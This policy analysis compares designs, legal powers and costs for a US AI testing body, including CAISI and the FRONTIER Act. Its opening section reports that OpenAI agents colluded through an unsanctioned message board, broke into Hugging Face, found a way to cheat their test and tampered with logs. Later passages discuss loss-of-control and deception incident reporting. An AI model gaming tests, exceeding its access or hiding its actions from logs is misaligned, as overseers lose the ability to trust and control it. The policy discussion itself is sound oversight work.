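METR investigated OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI was scoring their test.

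The contractor, Greenblatt (2026), adds that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Few outsiders could have learned this from the company's finished products.

METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from cuts that METR pointed out. But the investigation concentrated on July 7 to 13, the period OpenAI had defined as relevant. A commenter on the report's LessWrong page criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted outside investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR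 calls on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations.

METR has worked with Anthropic repeatedly and has sometimes criticised it. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and commented on what the public version left out. Two months later, METR (2026) judged that another Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. It also thought Anthropic had missed the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

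Much of the evidence behind that report was confidential, including internal tests and monitoring. METR had seen some of it through other work with Anthropic, but its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* did not judge whether the company was right to keep the confidential evidence out of the report.

The most serious redactions came in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's help with the research probably explained most of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

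Private testers can therefore get extensive access to a company and publish conclusions it may dislike. Anthropic gave METR access again after the critical review in May. But the companies decided when to invite METR and what readers could see. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions may well be sound, yet the public cannot check it, and METR had no power to publish over the company's objection. After its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR conceded that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Its work also cannot reveal much about developers that never invite it in.

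Government testers who rely on voluntary agreements have the same problem, as Britain's institute discovered in September. It comes more from lacking legal powers than from being private. Even without those powers, a government office has one advantage over METR. If a company insists on keeping evidence from the public, the office can still show it to officials who can act.

### No large public testing body

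The administration leans toward leaving testing to developers. Developers know their own models best, and under the September accord they have promised stress tests and outside audits. Liability for harm gives them another reason to be careful. Supporters of this approach would spend public money on making society more resilient by patching software, improving disease surveillance and speeding up emergency response.

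The best argument for resilience is that it works against every model. Testing American models before release doesn't reduce the risk from Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only months, so defenders must prepare for dangerous abilities to spread, however good the testing is. IFP, which wants a much larger CAISI, also recommends more investment in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

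Resilience still depends on early warning of which attacks new models make easier, because a hospital or power company cannot patch every flaw at once. AI developers could provide that warning, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey shows how a company can reach a reassuring conclusion from weak evidence without hiding anything.

Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent harms larger than they could pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to society is $10 billion, but a court can't collect more than the company is worth, so the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. A purely self-interested company would spend no more than that to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but an insurer would want someone to measure the risk before setting a price.

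Supporters might reply that the existing CAISI, the NSA and private evaluators can provide enough information without a large new program. That is plausible for cyber, where the NSA is already involved, but less convincing for biology or loss of control, which the June order's review does not cover. Some of the administration's allies also disagree. Mahmood, for example, writes that only the federal government can and should comprehensively assess AI systems for abilities that matter to national security.

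### The six designs compared

| Design | Speed of start | Access to secrets | Independence from developers | Fit with existing law | Support in each party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged CAISI | Months for more testing; about 18 months for FAS's full plan | Partial, with help from other agencies | Fairly high, but weaker if it also assists companies | Good for voluntary tests; Congress must provide money and permanence | Strong in both: a House committee backed authorization unanimously |
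| NSA or Energy Department laboratories | Already under way for cyber | Highest | High | Good for voluntary tests | A Republican administration chose the NSA; senators from both parties proposed the Energy Department |
| New office or regulator | Probably years | Depends on its statute | High if taxpayers fund it | Needs a new law; court rulings limit its independence | A Democrat has proposed one; the administration prefers cooperation |
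| FFRDCs as assessors | Months, using existing contracts | High | High, but they depend on their government sponsor | Good; the Defense Department could designate them | Neither party has taken a clear position |
| Supervised private evaluators | Weeks for an invited assessment; years for a whole sector | Low without clearances | Low if developers choose them; higher if a clearinghouse does | Voluntary audits are legal now; compulsory ones need a law | A Republican and a Democrat sponsor the main bill |
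| No large public body | Immediate | Only what existing offices can see | Low, since developers mostly judge themselves | Needs little new law | The Republican administration leans this way; CAISI's supporters in both parties want more |

The designs in the table can be combined. Congress could fund CAISI to set standards and test the most important models, while FFRDCs handle classified work and private evaluators cover the rest. CAISI would still need to build up enough expertise to check its contractors' work.

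### Disagreements about facts and about values

A single experiment could help settle some of these factual disputes, and it would cost little compared with building the wrong institution. Hadfield expects verifiers to compete by inventing better tests, while critics expect them to compete by being lenient. The government could give CAISI, an FFRDC and several private evaluators the same model, after its developer had planted and recorded weaknesses in it. The developer would pay some of the private evaluators, and a clearinghouse would pay the others. The results would show who found the most weaknesses, how long each took and whether the source of payment made a difference.

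The choice of testing body also depends on how much testing requires classified information. CAISI and Britain's institute have learned a good deal about models' hacking skills from unclassified tasks. Nuclear risks can't be tested this way, because the relevant answers are classified. If most cyber and biology tests can stay unclassified, the case for putting an intelligence agency in charge of all testing is weak, though the NSA would still need to test for the abilities it cannot discuss.

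People also disagree about how large the risks are, and choosing an institution won't settle that. IFP favors measures that have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the risks from automated research turn out to be small. A larger CAISI meets that standard fairly easily, since agencies need help choosing and securing AI systems anyway. A licensing regulator would slow releases whether or not the danger was real, so it does not meet the standard.

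No amount of evidence would settle some other disagreements. Hadfield presents private verification as a compromise between the right's distrust of government and the left's distrust of markets. People who fear state power more than corporate power will accept that testers miss some dangers if this prevents political control over which models reach the public. Others will accept some delays and mistakes by officials so that private companies don't decide alone. People are similarly divided over secrecy, because publishing test results lets outsiders correct the testers but may also help attackers.

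CAISI's supporters disagree about who should control it. Mahmood wants a statute that locks in the current mission and bars the office from any work on diversity. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hopes for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Both positions favor writing CAISI into law, but they would conflict once Congress had to decide who may dismiss the director or stop a report.

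## What legal powers would the body need?

A testing body needs three powers that companies' voluntary cooperation can't replace: to require prompt reports of dangerous incidents, to test a model even if its developer objects, and to order repairs. People disagree much more about a fourth, the power to block a model. The leading bill in Congress would let the Commerce Secretary halt a frontier model but would not give any federal office the right to test one.

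That bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July to replace their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write its detailed rules. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

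| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has started training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations | A public report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years | A published safety plan, a yearly audit, registration, and regular reports on internal use |
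| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier |

Congressman Jay Obernolte's office says the bill focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models. But a developer must pass both money tests to move up a tier, so one that spends billions and sells almost nothing stays at the bottom. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a LessWrong essay, mentions the start-up SSI, which is worth $32 billion and has a website of about 320 words. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

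### Published safety plans

The mildest power is to make companies publish how they manage severe risks. A company can rewrite a voluntary plan whenever it becomes inconvenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to follow its plan, justify any significant change within 30 days, and pay up to $1 million a day for a violation. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting that California, New York and Illinois have already enacted, so this power is the least controversial.

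Companies are more likely than officials to abuse a rule that fines companies for breaking their promises, because they can avoid fines by making vague ones. The bill therefore has the Under Secretary set minimum contents for the plans. An official could use this power to press unrelated demands, but the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves little room for that. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The model must also have helped with a weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escaped control.

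### Confidential reports and incident notices

Companies volunteer good news more readily than bad. A duty to report gives officials the bad news too, including what happens to models that only the company's own staff use. The FRONTIER Act would require a report within 72 hours of a developer having good reason to believe that one of four things had happened:

- someone had stolen, altered or gained unauthorized access to a model's weights;
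- a catastrophic risk had caused actual harm;
- the developer had lost control of a model;
- a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The earlier draft allowed 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers must normally send a summary of the risks from internal use every three months. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably have counted as a loss of control, so Commerce would have heard within days, whatever the company chose to publish.

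Confidential reports are valuable to rivals and to hackers, including those working for governments. An intelligence agency that read about an unfixed flaw might prefer to exploit it. The bill restricts the reports to officials who need them. It also lets state attorneys general opt in to receive them, which means more people could expose a cover-up or leak the reports.

The bill relies heavily on companies to report themselves. Any member of the public could confidentially report one of the four kinds of incident, but the channel does not cover other violations, such as ignoring the safety plan. An employee who used it would have no protection from dismissal under the bill. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation slightly overstates the problem when it objects that whistleblowers would have no way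 to report violations.

### Compelled access for testing

A government with a legal right to access models could test them even if their developers refused, which Britain's institute cannot do. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create this right most directly. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a system without complying would be illegal and carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

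The FRONTIER Act instead gives access to private verifiers, who could demand unredacted records, systems and staff interviews. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and read the evidence behind it, but government scientists would have no right to run the model themselves. CAISI would have no role. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, another LessWrong essay, notes that the bill never mentions it and that the earlier draft's special hiring powers and $100 million a year were dropped.

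Access matters most in an emergency. If the Commerce Secretary has published methods for judging a danger, the Secretary must apply them in a technical assessment before making a formal finding against a model. Without access, that assessment would depend on what the verifier and the company provided. A Secretary who had published no methods could make the finding without an assessment, which is a reason not to publish any.

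Officials could abuse compelled access by testing only the companies they dislike. Congress could limit this by requiring the same tests of every model above a threshold. Officials could also use a model's secrets for espionage, and a government copy of the weights might be easier to steal than the original. To reduce both risks, the law could require testers to work on the developer's premises unless they can show that they need a copy.

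### Required audits

The FRONTIER Act has two kinds of audit. A yearly audit checks whether a large developer followed its own plan. A continuous assessment checks whether a very large developer's plan is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company that follows a weak plan could therefore pass the yearly audit but fail the continuous assessment.

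At least every six months, the verifier reports to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't negotiate over the findings before officials see them. The developer then has 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier has seven more days to judge whether that response is adequate. METR had no comparable right when it reviewed Anthropic and OpenAI by invitation.

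Verifiers may still go easy on developers, since each developer chooses its own verifier. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be too dangerous, but a verifier could win a lot of business before that happened. The bill also protects verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. A victim would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, whereas financial auditors can be sued for carelessness. This protection should attract more firms to a new and risky trade, but it also removes one reason for them to be thorough.

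Officials could also abuse the licensing system by licensing only sympathetic firms or threatening a firm that reaches an unwelcome conclusion. The bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, report every year on the verifiers' independence from the AI industry. The bill has no equivalent check on their independence from the Under Secretary.

Industry has objected to the burden. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime". A more basic problem is that nobody yet knows how to do some of this work. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which critiques OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, finds that the proposed audits and severe-risk evaluations depend on methods that do not exist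 yet. There is also no method yet for weighing a model's benefits against its catastrophic risks, which verifiers would do twice a year under the FRONTIER Act.

### Orders to correct a fault

Most faults call for a repair. British testers have persuaded companies to make many repairs just by asking, probably because the fixes were cheap. A corrective order, which would legally require a company to fix a fault, would matter when the fix was expensive, such as rebuilding the company's security or keeping an internal model off the internet for months.

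The largest gap in the July bill is the lack of a clear way to enforce corrections. A verifier may recommend them, and the developer must describe what it intends to do in response, but the bill imposes no clear penalty if the developer intends to do nothing. The Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections mandatory. Otherwise, officials have to wait until the fault amounts to an emergency. As *Congress moves at tech pace* puts it, "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

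Trahan's revised November version would add corrective orders, assign evaluators to developers, and create an Office of AI Security to run the system. These changes address the two main weaknesses of the July text.

Officials could abuse corrective orders more quietly than a ban, because a model that stays on sale attracts less attention. An official might demand that a model answer political questions differently and call this a safety fix. A good statute would tie each order to a named catastrophic risk, require written reasons, and let the company use a different fix if it works as well as the one ordered.

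### Orders to block or halt a model

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Commerce Secretary, through a two-stage process, to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary determination. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The order lasts up to 45 days.
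2. **Final order.** The Secretary makes a written finding with reasons. The order lasts 90 days and is renewable any number of times, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

A company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days after the request to decide. At the hearing, the government must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. Breaking an order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully can go to prison for up to ten years.

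The word "imminent" restricts the Secretary less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as any risk that is foreseeable and material. So the risk has to exist now, but the disaster could be a year away. That helps a regulator facing a slow danger, but it also gives an unfriendly Secretary more discretion.

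A separate House bill from July would give a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that lawmakers introduced it days after the break-in at Hugging Face became public, and that it would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said it was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It would also require companies to have a way to switch a model off, without which they could not carry out a shutdown order.

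### Where the proposals stand

None of these proposals has become law. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | How fast | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act: incident report | Good reason to believe that one of four kinds of incident has happened | The developer reports; the Under Secretary reviews | 72 hours | The government must sue to collect a fine |
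| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce Secretary | Takes effect when served | Almost none of a provisional order; deferential review of a final one |
| July shutdown bill | An emergency involving a system judged capable of "catastrophic harm" | Department of Homeland Security | On the department's order | Ordinary rules for challenging an agency, unless the bill changes them |
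| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developing a very advanced system | Energy Department | Materials due on request; no release without compliance | Ordinary rules for challenging an agency |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk | A court, at the government's request | As fast as a judge will rule | Comes before the block |

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees on July 23 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, and he wanted to add rules on containing models after the Hugging Face break-in (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). LegiScan's September record showed no vote. On November 19, Trahan released a summary of her updated version and promised the full text later,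 Targeted News Service reported.

The SAFE AI Act is at a similar stage. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline on the same day as Trahan's summary (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In the Senate, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, put forward a framework in October. Outlines and frameworks show what their sponsors want but do not commit anyone to a legal test, a time limit or a court, so the table leaves out these two and Trahan's update.

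Politico published Anthropic's draft in October. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding state laws, which is a separate dispute.

If Congress passed the July text unchanged, the Secretary could use the bill's strongest power, issuing emergency orders, from the day it became law. The incident-reporting system would follow within 180 days, and safety plans and yearly audits within a year. Very large developers would have to hire a licensed verifier within a year after the government licensed the first available one, so continuous assessment might not begin until 2028. In the meantime, the Secretary would have little more information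 than the government has now when deciding whether to halt models.

### A dangerous capability two weeks before release

Suppose each proposal is law and fully working, and a very large developer plans to release a model on day 14. On day 0, its staff find that the model can break into a water utility's control systems without human help.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the discovery does not trigger the 72-hour deadline, because nobody has stolen the weights, no one has been hurt, and the model has neither escaped nor deceived its developer. The company must follow its own safety plan, which may forbid the release. It must also publish its risk assessments, but it can wait until the day of release.

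The licensed verifier is the government's best chance of learning of a danger in time. Suppose the verifier asks for recent test results on day 4 and concludes on day 7 that the danger is imminent. It must tell the Commerce Secretary by day 10. The Secretary gives the company two days to fix the problem, is not satisfied, and serves a provisional order on day 12. If the company asks for a hearing that day, the Secretary has until day 42 to decide. The provisional order expires by day 57 unless a final order replaces it.

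If the verifier doesn't ask until its next scheduled review, the company can release the model on day 14, and the government finds out at the same time as the public. A developer with $3 billion in revenue would have no continuous verifier.

Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could already have the model's weights, and its testers might find the capability before the company did. If they had asked for all internal test results as they came in, they would also see the company's finding quickly. But the bill makes release depend on taking part in the program rather than on passing a test, so a company that had handed over everything the department asked for could still release the model on day 14. The department could warn other agencies, which would need some other legal power to stop the release.

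Under Anthropic's draft, if an evaluator alerts the government on day 10, officials have four days to turn a technical finding into evidence, bring a case and persuade a judge. Courts can issue emergency orders that quickly, but the company's experts will know the model far better than the government's do. The judge will also have to decide how much to trust an evaluator that no official has licensed. If the government loses or runs out of time, the company releases the model.

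In all three cases, the outcome depends on how early the government finds out. Congress could improve any of them by also requiring companies to report, before release, test results that cross their own danger thresholds. This would add little work for companies, since they already have to know their results to follow their own plans.

### Should the government be able to block a model?

The argument for giving the body legal powers is that a developer may not voluntarily cancel a profitable product when other people would bear much of the damage. A September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by AI companies. Its signatories include Public Citizen, from the left, and the Institute for Family Studies, from the right.

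Supporters can also point out that the FRONTIER Act would limit the government's power as well as grant it. Its emergency process would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could sue if an official tried to do so any other way.

However, this protection applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the government's reason for acting. The Commerce Department justified its June letter to Anthropic under export control law, and a future Secretary could do the same by citing foreign access. The protection also does little about private requests like the one that delayed GPT-5.6, since a company that gives in to a request is unlikely to sue over it.

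The most serious objection is that the power could be misused for political ends. Under the July text, a Secretary who wanted to punish a company could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, without a technical assessment. The Secretary could also give no warning by claiming there was no time. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary, but appoints that official and may ignore the advice. The Secretary may also choose the hearing officer. Congress would receive a copy of the order within three days, but the Secretary would not have to publish it.

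The company would have almost no access to a court before a final order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law itself, or the Secretary's authority under it, is unconstitutional. A company that accepted the law but alleged political retaliation might not qualify. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a similar one could end before a judge heard an ordinary challenge. The Secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts, but a company could lose its lead over competitors during even one 45-day order.

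Blocking a model also has limited effect. An order binds the developer and those who act with it, but it would be hard to enforce against a Chinese laboratory. Open models are only months behind, so blocking an American model delays access to similar capabilities by a few months at most, and it may keep a useful tool from defenders. A company that expects bad results to lead to a ban also has a reason to look less hard for them.

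Much of the disagreement comes down to how sure the government should have to be. Suppose that blocking a model costs society *C*, that the disaster it would prevent costs *H*, and that the chance of the disaster is *p*. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

If a model could cause a disaster costing $10 billion, and delaying its release would cost $500 million, the government should block it whenever the chance of disaster is above 5%. Requiring proof that disaster is more likely than not, the usual standard in civil cases, would let through many models that are too dangerous to release. But of the models with a 5% chance of disaster, 19 out of 20 would not have caused one. Even a regulator that made these decisions perfectly would therefore look wrong nearly every time, and outsiders would need to see the evidence to distinguish it from a regulator that was making excuses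 to hurt a company.

The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" standard seems low enough to allow a block at 5%. A court would then overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful, which is hard for a company to prove. Anthropic's draft would have a judge rule first, which protects companies better but leaves the public at risk while the case is argued. How strict the draft would be depends on what counts as showing an imminent risk. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* says recent shutdown proposals from California and Congress assume somebody can recognize an imminent catastrophe. It recommends deciding in advance what evidence would trigger an order and testing whether the shutdown procedure works.

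A compromise would let the Secretary act first but require a judge's approval soon afterward. Similarly, a federal court's restraining order normally expires after 14 days if the court issued it without hearing the other side. A provisional order with a 14-day limit would still have stopped the water-utility model in the example, and the limit would have brought the Fable 5 dispute before a judge while the models were still suspended.

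## What would the people, computers and premises cost?

Think tanks estimate that a federal office able to do most of what the government already asks of CAISI would cost roughly $50 million to $155 million a year. Setting it up, including a computing site secure enough to hold closed models' weights, could cost another $155 million to $275 million. Congress gave CAISI at most $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30. That supports about 22 people, who can test one model at a time for one kind of risk but do little more.

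### The competing figures

The last column of the table divides each annual amount by $457,000, the average cost per person in IFP's plan for a full-sized CAISI.

| Annual amount | Source and date | Status | People it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress, fiscal 2026 (January 2026) | Appropriated | 22 |
| $20 million | House bill to authorize CAISI (June 2026) | Approved in committee | 44 |
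| $26 million | IFP's "limited" CAISI (spring 2026) | Proposal | 57 |
| $27 million | President's request for fiscal 2027 (April 2026) | Awaiting Congress | 59 |
| $50–100 million | Mahmood, America First Policy Institute (March 2026) | Proposal | 109–219 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" CAISI (spring 2026) | Proposal | 184 |
| $100 million | Amendment to the House bill (June 2026) | Withdrawn by its sponsor | 219 |
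| $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set up | FAS's CAISI+ (2025) | Proposal | 80–150 technical staff, by FAS's own count |

The $20 million in the House bill is only an authorization, and it is less than the administration requested. Appropriators sometimes exceed an authorization, but a low one gives them a reason not to. The bill's sponsor, Representative Obernolte, called the figure "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, Roll Call reports. He withdrew the amendment because he thought nobody could yet say how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored a higher figure and promised to settle the amount later.

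Administrations of both parties have sought more money for CAISI or its predecessor than Congress had been providing. President Biden requested $50 million for the predecessor for fiscal 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). In mid-2025 the office was running on $10 million a year. In January 2026 the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Obernolte that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", FedScoop reported.

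The administration's current request to Congress would raise CAISI's budget by about $16 million. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing for a July hearing, divides the increase into $11 million for evaluating American and foreign systems and $5 million for work that includes publishing evaluations of frontier models. The administration has since put those public evaluations on hold.

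### The missing 2027 appropriation

Congress had not passed a full-year appropriation for fiscal 2027 by early December. The government was running on a stopgap law due to expire on December 11, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. The U.S. House of Representatives' December draft, *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026), would extend it to March 19, 2027. Under a stopgap law, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and can't start new programs.

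Funding CAISI at the previous year's rate may amount to a cut. IFP put CAISI's 2026 resources at about $15 million, which included part of a $10 million loan from the federal technology fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. Unless CAISI saved some of the loan, it began the new fiscal year with about a third less money while its work was growing.

The House's spending bill would cut NIST's research account to $725 million, $119 million less than before, excluding local projects, according to a summary by House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Bloomberg Tax's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026) reports that the Appropriations Committee approved the bill in May by 32 votes to 28, along party lines. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release its version until November.

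Because the account that funds CAISI is shrinking, extra money for the center has to come from other scientists' work. The President's request would cut NIST's quantum work by $28 million and its biotechnology work by $19 million while raising AI by $17 million. CAISI therefore competes for money with other NIST programs, some of which have their own supporters in Congress.

### What the average cost hides

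IFP's figure of $457,000 a person starts with the top ordinary federal salary in Washington. It multiplies this by 1.8 to cover benefits and running costs, adds 10% for other overhead, and then adds 10% for contracts and 8% for computing:

$195,200 × 1.8 × 1.10 × 1.18 ≈ $456,000.

Multiplying the average by 184 people gives about $84 million. Two other figures suggest that this average is about right. Mahmood counts 20 to 30 full-time employees at CAISI, a range that includes the 22 that $10 million should support. The President's request would increase CAISI's funding by $16 million to pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST, or about $472,000 a post.

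The average is less reliable for estimating what a particular team would cost. IFP applies one salary to everyone, which it acknowledges overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers. If CAISI paid the $500,000 that a median software engineer earns at an AI company, salaries alone would add about $305,000 a person, and the $84 million would support about 110 people instead of 184.

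Computing is a bigger problem for a small office. IFP sets the computing budget at a fixed share of staff costs, so an office of 22 people would have about $680,000 a year, compared with $5.7 million for the full-sized one. But the cost of testing a model depends on how long it runs, and a small team needs runs as long as a large team's. An office that cuts its computing budget in line with its staff therefore risks understating a model's abilities, as Britain's institute has warned.

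Writing tests also costs more than running them. IFP assigns $24.6 million to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the industry. It expects many tests to stay useful for years, so engineers could move from writing them to running them. That seems optimistic for hacking and mathematics, where several tests have become too easy for models within months, so an office would probably need to keep most of its test writers.

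IFP's model also has no separate line for a highly secure building. FAS's plan includes one, which helps explain why the plan costs roughly $840,000 to $1 million a year for each technical employee. The figure is also high because FAS's budget has to cover lawyers, managers and other support staff, who are not counted among its 80 to 150 technical employees.

### Hiring people who could earn more elsewhere

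Federal managers can pay somewhat more than the ordinary salary ceiling. According to Mahmood, agencies may add a bonus of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), but total pay for ordinary staff cannot exceed $250,600. Someone at the top of the scale would reach that limit with a 28% bonus and still earn only about half the median at an AI company. OPM can approve "critical position pay" above the limit for particular jobs. NIST also has special senior pay scales for scientists, which IFP thinks would be needed for research leaders.

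Hiring speed is a separate problem, and the government has already done more about it. OPM has given agencies direct-hire authority for technical AI jobs through 2028, which lets a manager choose a qualified candidate without most of the ranking and selection rules that slow federal hiring. This authority doesn't help attract candidates, which Mahmood considers harder.

The House bill would let CAISI hire a limited number of "critical technical experts". Obernolte proposed removing the limit, then withdrew that amendment too, saying the right number was not yet clear. A limit reassures legislators who worry about officials handing out well-paid jobs outside the normal rules. But it could leave CAISI with money it can't spend on the people it most needs, particularly if Congress later raises the budget to $100 million. Congress could set the limit as a share of CAISI's staff, so that it would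 rise with the budget. Mahmood suggests a similar government-wide program that would let each agency hire up to 20 AI experts on flexible terms.

CAISI can also borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and federally funded laboratories under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but not from companies, where most specialists in frontier models work. The Pentagon has had a separate exchange program with private companies since 2017. Mahmood wants Congress to extend that program to AI jobs across the government. This extension would require rules to stop borrowed staff from judging their employers' models.

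The largest new source of recruits is the US Tech Force, which OPM announced in December 2025. Each planned cohort has 1,000 fellows, who spend one or two years in technical jobs at federal agencies. The program received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month. This suggests many technologists will consider government work if actively recruited, though those who expressed interest might not accept a job. Agencies have to pay the fellows' salaries. Mahmood proposes that Congress contribute $50 million, enough to cover a third of the cost. He also wants CAISI to have preferential access to the fellows.

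Mahmood's proposed Tech Force Reserve would suit model testing well. Its members would work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their private-sector jobs. A reservist could help with several month-long tests, then return to a job that keeps their skills current. The main difficulty would be finding people who have recent experience with frontier models but don't work for a company whose models CAISI tests.

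Contractors could sometimes start sooner than employees. IFP's plan allows about $7 million a year for outside specialists. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor its own FFRDC, which would have more freedom over staffing. Setting up a new laboratory would take time, so it would not solve CAISI's immediate shortage.

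There is little evidence about how well any of this works at CAISI, which seems to have published no figures on how long it takes to fill a job or how many of its staff leave. The best-known departures are its last two directors. FAS's 18-month recruitment schedule looks optimistic, since Britain's institute took about three years to reach a similar size with far more money. Congress could require CAISI to report hiring times and departures every year, which would cost almost nothing and show whether pay or procedure is the main obstacle.

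### Why a secure site takes so long

An office needs its own protected site only if it wants to hold the weights of closed models. A single theft of those weights would give a rival permanent access to the whole model.

The research organization RAND defines numbered security levels for protecting model weights. At Level 4, a site can withstand routine attacks by the most capable foreign hackers. IFP told the White House in 2025 that no AI training data center had reached that level. FAS wants CAISI's main site to reach Level 5, which should withstand even a hostile government that makes stealing the model a top priority.

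FAS wants the core of the Level 5 site to be air-gapped, meaning no network connects it to the outside world, so staff would have to carry models and results in and out. The builders would have to check the supply chain for tampered parts and screen everyone with access. They would also have to protect the chips themselves, because attackers can sometimes recover secrets from a chip's electromagnetic emissions. In 2025, IFP wrote that the built-in protections on the latest Nvidia chips worked for a single rack of servers but were not robust enough to cover a whole cluster.

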